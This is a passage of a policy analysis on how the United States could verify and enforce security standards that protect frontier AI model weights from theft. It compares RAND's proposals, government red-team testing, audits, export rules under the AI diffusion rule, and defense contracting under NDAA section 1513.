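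These reports would be less reliable for theft. A developer with poor monitoring discovers few intrusions, so it may look safer than a careful rival that reports every attempt. The 72-hour reporting period also starts only when the developer notices an intrusion. A thief with a fast connection can copy the weights in under a day, so even a prompt report would often come after the theft. The regulator should treat a long run of reports with few or no intrusions as a reason to test the developer's monitoring.

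Inspectors often also advise the companies they inspect, as officials did under the chemical plant program. The advice probably improved security, but an official who helped write a plan will find it awkward to call it inadequate later. The regulator could have one team advise and another inspect.

### Government teams that try to break in

A red team imitates attackers to find out whether an attack would succeed. The NSA, CISA and the military services already run red teams, and defense contractors can use some of their services for free. Mitch and colleagues propose that NSA or CISA teams regularly test the developers in their highest tier. They also suggest offering the service to AI companies even if Congress creates no new rules.

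These teams can do some things that private ones usually can't. Some use classified intelligence to copy the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers. Their tests can also run longer. CISA's team spent eight months on one federal agency, including nearly 200 days testing its defenses. Mitch and colleagues looked at the websites of several private firms and found that their tests typically last two to three months. The military's teams have worked with national laboratories and universities since at least 2022 on tests designed for AI systems.

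A break-in test can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. The team might take over a backup technician's account, restore the weights to a disk and show the company how it did so. It should not take the real weights, because its copy would then need guarding too. The company could instead put a decoy file of the same size on the same system, and also check whether anyone noticed a terabyte leaving the network.

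A red-team test covers only the attack routes the team tries, and the team can't legally try some of the worst ones on RAND's list, such as armed seizure of a building. It can send an engineer a fake email, but it can't threaten her family. It also can't easily test whether a foreign intelligence service has already recruited an employee.

Skilled people are the scarcest resource. The military's red teams are in high demand and already have trouble hiring and keeping staff. CISA lost red team staff in early 2025 after the government's efficiency reviews. Offering free tests does nothing to solve this shortage and may make the waiting list longer.

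Developers may also be reluctant. Mitch and colleagues expect them to worry about trade secrets, customers' privacy, disruption, and attracting more government scrutiny by revealing their flaws. A company might also wonder whether the NSA would report every software flaw it found, since the agency could use some of them in its own operations abroad. The researchers suggest agreeing on a test's limits in advance and starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the government works openly with the company's own defenders. The exercise would build trust and fix some problems, but it wouldn't show whether the defenders would notice a real intruder, because they would know the team was there.

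### The steps in RAND's three plans

Mitch and colleagues combine these verifiers differently in each of their sketches.

| | Government-enforced standard | Federal purchasing program | Industry certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The developer registers its models and assesses itself. | A federal office sets a security level based on how agencies will use the model. | The developer registers its model and assesses itself. |
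| Plan | The regulator assigns a tier, and developers in the top two tiers submit a security plan. | The developer submits a security plan. | The developer submits security documents when it registers. |
| Outside check | The regulator reviews the plan and inspects. In the top tier, a government team also tries to break in. | An accredited assessor tests the developer's security. | An independent assessor audits the developer. |
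| Decision | The regulator approves the plan. | The federal office grants authorization. | A committee of the industry body grants the certificate. |
| Afterward | The developer reports incidents and risks, and audits continue. | Scans, incident reports and audits continue, with renewal after a set period, such as two years. | Monitoring and reassessments continue, and the body publishes each model's status. |

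The purchasing program's tests fall well short of its requirements. For models that handle Secret or Top Secret data, Mitch and colleagues suggest the equivalent of SL5. Yet the plan relies on a private assessor and includes no government break-in test. A private firm could check whether the developer had installed the SL5 controls, but not whether they would stop an attacker with 1,000 people and a billion dollars. The government-enforced standard includes government tests even though it targets only about SL3 and SL4. If an agency wants SL5 for its most sensitive work, its own red teams should take part in the assessment.

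The industry certificate could expose a developer's weakest defenses to its competitors, because the committees would include people from leading AI developers and one committee would review the audit results. The plan includes a neutral panel for disputes but no method for keeping findings from rivals. The simplest solution would be to let independent security experts alone see the full reports and to share only the decision with other members.

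The lightest tier of the government-enforced standard is easier to justify. Developers in that tier would register their models, certify their own compliance and report serious incidents. The regulator would also collect estimates of how much computing power each developer used in training and where that power came from. It could compare these estimates with cloud companies' bills, which could help it catch a developer that had placed itself in too low a tier.

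### Secret findings and clean results

The strongest objection to outside verification is that a thief could use a good report on a developer's defenses to choose what to attack. This objection becomes stronger as the verifier becomes more thorough. An assessor with ten clients might hold descriptions of weak points across the whole American frontier AI industry, which would make it a more attractive target than any one client.

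The risk of someone stealing the detailed findings is manageable if they stay on the developer's premises. The assessor could read documents and run tests there, leave the full report behind, and take away only a list of which requirements the company met. An inspector could return to read the report when necessary. This would make it harder for a regulator to compare companies, but a hacker who broke into the regulator's network would find much less.

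Mitch and colleagues propose that the regulator publish an annual report on common weaknesses without naming companies. Omitting names is enough to hide a company's identity in an industry with thousands of members, but a report on ten AI developers could still give one away. If it noted that a developer with data centers in three states had failed to encrypt its backups, readers would soon work out which one. The regulator should leave out such details and publish only after the company has fixed the problem.

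Another objection is that very few assessors can imitate a state attacker. NIST's first draft asked developers testing whether people can misuse a model to compare the test team's skill, resources and time with those of the real attacker and to account for any gap. That advice would suit break-in tests too. By that comparison, an eight-month government test might come close to an SL3 attacker, which has ten skilled people and several months, but it would fall well short of an SL4 attacker, which has 100 people and a year.

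A weak team's failure to get in is also weak evidence. Suppose an inspector believes there is a probability $p$ that a route to the weights exists, and a test team has a probability $d$ of finding such a route if there is one. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a route still exists is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If $p$ is 50% and the team's chance of finding an existing route, $d$, is 20%, a clean result lowers the inspector's estimate from 50% to about 44%. If $d$ is 60%, the estimate falls to 29%, and if $d$ is 90%, it falls to 9%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows $d$ for any real team. Still, a certificate that a company "passed penetration testing" is nearly meaningless without details about who did the testing and for how long.

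Passing an audit can also create false confidence, because the standard may have left something out and the company may change its systems the following week. NIST's first draft asked developers to state the period over which the results of a misuse test apply. A security assessment should also state how long its results apply, and two years seems too long for a company that may build several data centers in that time.

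Verification is still worthwhile, since an unverified company may be just as insecure and know less about it. But certificates should be worded modestly. A statement such as "As of this date, this team had tried these methods for eight months and had not reached the weights" would be honest and more useful to a buyer than a seal.

### Ten developers instead of a million

HIPAA's regulator oversees more than a million organizations. Sixty investigators, each completing one audit a week for 50 weeks a year, would need more than 300 years to audit them all. Self-assessments, random audits and complaints are the only practical methods at that scale.

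If a federal standard covered ten developers, the same 60 investigators would amount to six per developer. The regulator could inspect every company each year, learn how its systems worked, and return to check whether it had fixed the problems investigators found.

Break-in tests would still be expensive. Testing ten developers for eight months each would take 80 months of work, so testing all of them every year would require about seven full-time teams, and testing them every two years would require four. That would be a lot for agencies already short of red team staff, but it is small enough for Congress to fund. The government could begin with the two or three companies whose models would do the most harm if stolen.

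A small industry also has disadvantages. Regulators who deal with the same ten companies every month may become too friendly with them, and some will hope to work for them. Each failure also matters more. A regulator of a million clinics can accept that some will always be careless, but one careless frontier developer may be enough for a foreign state to steal the weights it wants. Random sampling would therefore be a poor way to check frontier developers.

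The most sensible arrangement would have inspectors visit every frontier developer each year, with less frequent break-in attempts by government teams. Between inspections, private assessors could handle routine checks, such as reviewing logs and access lists. Attestations would still be useful for dates and numbers, as long as inspectors checked some of them. A standard that also covered smaller models, as the lowest tier in RAND's plan does, would apply to many more developers, and the regulator would have to rely more on self-certification for them.

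### Recent audit measures

Three recent measures also deal with AI audits: Illinois SB 315, California's AB 1405 and the voluntary White House accord of September 29. An audit requirement protects weights only if the auditor must examine their security and has something to compare it with. An auditor who can compare a developer only with its own safety policy, for example, can confirm that the company kept its promises, but those promises may barely cover theft. The first thing to look for in a law such as SB 315 is whether it meets both conditions.

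A registry of auditors, the idea behind AB 1405, could help a developer or regulator find one. It would be more useful for protecting weights if it recorded which auditors can test storage systems and controls on insiders, because an expert on biased hiring software may know nothing about either. The accord is voluntary, so a company could learn from an auditor that its backup technician can steal the weights and still delay fixing the problem.

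## Making the standard binding: statute, contracts and export rules

If an auditor finds that a backup technician could steal a company's model weights, someone needs the power to make the company fix the problem. Congress could give that power to a regulator. Without a new law, federal agencies could refuse to buy from the company, or the Commerce Department could deny it an export license. Developers could also agree to enforce the standard on one another. These options would apply to different companies, and sometimes to different copies of the same weights.

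NIST's voluntary publications have often become binding through federal contracting. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP require contractors to implement SP 800-53, and certain contracts require SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk. The draft on AI data centers could become binding in the same way.

### RAND's four approaches

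Mitch and colleagues compare their three sketches with a fourth approach, in which developers regulate themselves and the government helps.

| Approach | Who leads, and on what authority | Enforcement tools | Security | Likely compliance | Light burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standard | An expanded CAISI, under a new law | Corrective plans, fines, halts to training or release, public naming | High | High | Low |
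| Federal purchasing program | An AI branch of FedRAMP, under White House budget office guidance and acquisition rules | Corrective plans, suspension or loss of authorization | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate | A new industry consortium, by its members' agreement | Corrective plans, suspension or loss of the certificate, public naming | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Developers, with help from federal agencies | None | Low | Low | High |

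The ratings are the researchers' judgments, since they had little data on how secure organizations are under existing programs. The compliance rating also combines how many developers a program covers with how many of them comply. HIPAA, for example, has very broad coverage but a poor compliance record. The researchers rate the burden of the industry certificate as light in one comparison and moderate in another. Their ranking from strictest to loosest is believable, but the difference between "medium" and "medium-low" means little.

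Under the government-enforced standard, the president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate confirmation, to oversee major decisions. A developer that failed an inspection would first receive a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. The regulator could fine it if it missed the deadline:

- $100,000 to $500,000 for a moderate violation, such as reporting an incident late;
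- $500,000 to $10 million for repeatedly failing to implement core controls;
- at least $10 million for a critical violation, such as willful negligence, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixes it.

This sequence gives a company a reason to delay expensive controls, because it could wait until an inspector noticed a missing one, install it within 30 days and pay no penalty. Thirty days is also a long time to leave a known vulnerability unfixed, since a thief with a fast connection can copy a terabyte in less than a day. The regulator could halt training or release after a severe violation, but neither step protects finished weights on an exposed server, so it would also need the power to order the company to disconnect that server the same day.

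Mitch and colleagues would cap a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, such as 2%. At 2%, a company with $20 billion in revenue would have a cap of $400 million, which a critical violation would reach after 78 days. A startup with $5 million in revenue and $1 billion from investors could owe at most $100,000, the smallest fine on the scale. The European Union's data protection law, which the researchers cite for comparison, allows large fines even for companies with little revenue, because its maximum is 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

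The purchasing program could start sooner because it needs no new law. The White House budget office would issue a memo, and the council that writes federal acquisition rules would add a clause to contracts. Its weakness is that the required security depends on how sensitive the government's data is. A model that handles personnel records would need only the equivalent of SL1 to SL3, while one that analyzes Secret intelligence would need SL5. This is a sensible way to protect the government's information, but it protects the model poorly because a thief gains just as much from the weights whichever data the model handles.

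An industry consortium could start without the government but would have little power over its members. Mitch and colleagues found that even the industry-led programs for the electric grid and payment cards depend on government-authorized powers for enforcement. The consortium's main threat would be to announce that a developer had lost its certificate, which would matter only if customers cared. A store's customers suffer directly when a thief takes their card numbers, but a company that rents an AI model might notice no change after someone stole the weights, so it has less reason to pay extra for a certified developer.

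Voluntary collaboration would let each developer choose its own security. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government name a single liaison for AI companies, share classified warnings faster and help screen employees, as it already does for transportation workers. A company can't easily do these things alone. These measures would be just as useful under a mandatory standard, so Congress could start them now without deciding whether to regulate.

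### Duties to describe security

Executive Order 14110 came closest to imposing a general federal duty concerning weights, using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government who owned and held the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

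The order cited no security standard for developers to meet, so a company that truthfully reported weak protection would have satisfied the reporting duty. Officials could still have learned from the reports which companies needed help and what the industry's normal practice was, which would be useful to anyone drafting a standard. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

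California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, creates a similar duty but requires developers to publish a safety framework. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The framework must describe, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for keeping insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. Developers may remove details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

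SB 53 also requires these companies to follow their own frameworks, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could be penalized for breaking a published promise that two people will approve every copy of its model weights, but it risks much less if it promises only "appropriate access controls." The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove the precise commitments that an inspector would want. A federal minimum would fix this by setting some precise requirements for every company.

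How long California's rule lasts depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. If Congress did so without adding its own security requirement, developers would no longer have to publish their practices.

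### The AI diffusion rule

The most detailed federal requirements for protecting weights appeared in an export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office. With exceptions, the rule required a license to send advanced AI chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The bureau wanted companies to store those weights abroad only under strict security.

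The control covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria but expected some would soon. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful open model. The second exemption tied the control to marginal risk, since each larger open release would exempt more closed models. But a closed model trained with more efficient methods could be exempt even if it was more dangerous than the open one.

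The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets out the security conditions. They applied to "validated end users," data center operators that BIS had approved to receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. An approved operator had to:

- protect its data centers under SP 800-53 at the level FedRAMP calls High, plus nine named controls;
- treat weights and secret training methods as high-impact information;
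- have an accredited outside assessor attest to its compliance every year;
- keep advanced weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used;
- screen everyone with unescorted access and run an insider-threat program.

In these conditions, BIS settled several questions that NIST has since left open. BIS chose the high baseline, while NIST assumes the moderate one in its January 2026 outline. BIS also required a yearly outside check, whereas NIST AI 800-1 does not name a verifier. The nine additional controls included physical break-in tests but not AC-3(2), the catalog's two-person rule.

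BIS also wrote a limit on how fast data could leave. Operators had to set a maximum rate for every connection through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow interface, such as one that only answers questions. For a one-terabyte model, the dividing line is

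$$B = \frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{182.5 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds}} \approx 0.5 \text{ megabits per second}.$$

The answers from a popular model would exceed that speed many times over, so BIS allowed faster connections if their functions were tightly limited. Because BIS set a time rather than a speed, the threshold speed depends on the size of the model. For the same model compressed to 250 gigabytes, it falls to about 0.13 megabits per second.

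BIS could also penalize violations heavily by revoking an operator's approved status or denying it chips, which a data center company needs to do any AI business. But the conditions applied only to companies that sought the status, so a developer could have kept every copy of its weights in the United States, not applied, and had no duty under them.

Operators had until January 15, 2026, to meet the diffusion rule's main security conditions, but the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO, the congressional watchdog, accepted the department's position that the rescission was not yet final. But it found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The conditions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.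 BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

For eighteen months, the United States had a detailed security rule for weights that nobody had to follow. Much of the public dispute was about chips. In March 2026, the Commerce Department called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and denied that it was returning to it, but confirmed that officials were discussing new terms for chip exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The conditions for weights ended with the rest of the rule, although a later administration could copy most of them into a domestic standard.

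### Export controls by letter

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how quickly the department can act without a general rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The letter covered access to two models by foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States. A second letter on June 26 exempted those employees for one of the models.

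In principle, the department could use such a license to require better security, even inside the United States. An AI company would need the license to keep its foreign researchers at work, and the license could require the company to follow SP 800-171. This would make Whitaker's plan binding without new legislation.

Private letters would be a poor way to run a standard, however. The government never published the June order in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Companies cannot comment on a requirement that arrives in a private letter, and their competitors cannot tell whether they face the same one. An official can also withdraw the requirement with another letter.

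The legal basis is uncertain too. Mondaq says the control on a model is novel, as is the claim that giving someone access to the model is an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises a related doubt about BIS's November rule, which restricts the use of chips over the internet. BIS had supported a bill to give it that power, which suggests the agency thought it needed legislation, but Congress has not passed the bill. A developer facing a costly security condition would have good reason to challenge the department's authority in court.

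### Security terms in defense contracts

Congress has already passed one law on protecting weights, in the annual defense authorization act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires and to write it into contract rules.

The law covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI under an agreement with the department. It protects weights, source code, training data, and details of the methods used to build the system, so it covers some of the algorithmic secrets that worry Whitaker. Congress told the department to draw on NIST's SP 800 series and to extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' cybersecurity.

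The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. That would probably be well above SL3, for which RAND's benchmark is SP 800-171. The level of protection must also match the danger that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. That danger is a better basis for protecting weights than the sensitivity of the government's data, which RAND's purchasing program uses to set the level.

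Contractors have no new duty under section 1513 until the department amends its contract rules, and Congress set no deadline for that. It asked only for a status update by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). A companion provision, section 1512, required a review, due on August 31, of how the department secures AI, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Neither the update nor the review would bind contractors. CMMC began with the defense act for fiscal 2020 and was not final until the autumn of 2025. If the new framework took as long, developers would face its requirements in about 2031.

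The definition of what the law protects could also cause a dispute. Suppose a developer sells the department a model that it also offers to the public. One copy of the weights runs in a classified data center and 30 identical copies run in commercial ones. The weights are a component of a system the department has acquired, so the department could reasonably demand protection for all 31 copies. But Congress told the department to tailor the rules narrowly to the technology and to each contractor's tasks, and a developer could argue that this limits the rules to the copy in the classified center. If the developer won, a thief could get the same weights by stealing one of the 30 commercial copies, which the rules would not cover.

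This problem already exists in ordinary federal purchasing. Mitch and colleagues note that agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through government-approved cloud services even though the companies do not have to apply the full set of controls to their own development systems. The final contract clause should therefore cover every copy of a model that the department uses, wherever the developer keeps it.

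### When a developer declines the contract

A contract clause binds only the companies that sign it. Suppose a developer expects $200 million a year in profit from defense work, but meeting the strictest tier would cost it $500 million a year. It would be better off turning the work down. The government would then have no contractual power over how the developer stored its weights, even if its model were the most capable in the country.

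Extending the clause to every copy would make developers more likely to leave, because they would have to secure their whole business to keep one customer. The companies furthest from meeting the standard would have to spend the most, so they would have the strongest reason to leave. Mitch and colleagues similarly note that the fear of losing developers limits how strict the requirements of their purchasing program can be. An agency that badly needed a particular model might also grant its developer an exception.

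Supporters of contract rules can answer that few companies want to run two security systems. Crowell & Moring expects the defense requirements to influence the wider market because the department buys so much. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for section 1513, argues that it will give vendors a market incentive to guard against model theft. This is plausible for cheap controls such as access logs, which a company might as well install everywhere, but less so for isolated networks and secure rooms, which cost more with each added site.

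Contract rules also don't cover models that the government has not bought. A developer might use its best model internally for months to speed up its research, before any agency has a contract for it. Theft during that period could do the most damage to the company's lead, and only a law or a much broader contract would cover the model then.

The government could instead attach security terms to something developers find harder to give up, as the diffusion rule did with chips for overseas data centers. But a developer with all its data centers in the United States doesn't need an export license to buy American chips. Only a statute would bind such a company even if it turned down government contracts.

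### Cost and competitiveness

A serious objection to a mandatory standard, which Mitch and colleagues acknowledge, is that strict requirements could slow even rich developers and help foreign competitors, such as those in China, that may not face similar rules. Smaller American companies would have more trouble paying for compliance, which could leave the largest developers with fewer rivals. Unlike in nuclear power, there is little history of security failures at private AI companies harming society, and developers already have a commercial reason to guard their most valuable property.

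Industry leaders made a related argument about the diffusion rule in congressional testimony quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). OpenAI's Sam Altman favored "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion," though he added that this didn't mean having no guardrails. Lisa Su, head of the chip company AMD, asked for simple rules that would let allies protect American technology. Both were talking about who may buy American products. A rule about locks and access lists does not restrict sales, so their testimony is weak evidence of what a security standard would cost.

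The best argument for a mandatory rule is that the public bears much of the harm from a theft, while a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Mitch and colleagues report that former employees of leading AI companies said security was lax because of a fear of slowing down. A rule that applied to all American companies would remove that disadvantage among them, but not between them and Chinese companies.

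Congress did not settle the dispute in section 1513. It told the Defense Department to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. A rough calculation shows what the department would need to know. Let $L$ be America's lead over its closest foreign rival in months, and suppose that one theft would erase it. If a control lowers the chance of theft from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the lead it can be expected to save is

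$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L.$$

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review. With an eight-month lead, lowering the chance of theft from 8% to 3% would save an expected 0.4 months, or about 12 days. That would easily justify a two-approval rule that took engineers a few hours, but not a control that delayed the next model by a month. If the chance of theft were 50% and the control lowered it to 10%, the expected saving would be 3.2 months, and even a slow and expensive control could be worthwhile.

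The calculation understates the value of security because it leaves out misuse and counts only one theft, although an intruder who stayed in the network could also take every later model. But the result depends mostly on the chance of theft, which nobody can estimate well, so both sides can reach the answer they prefer. The argument about competitiveness is therefore strongest against the slowest controls, such as isolating the networks where researchers work. Even if the chance of theft is low, that argument is a weak reason to omit access limits, logs and two-person approval, which take little time.
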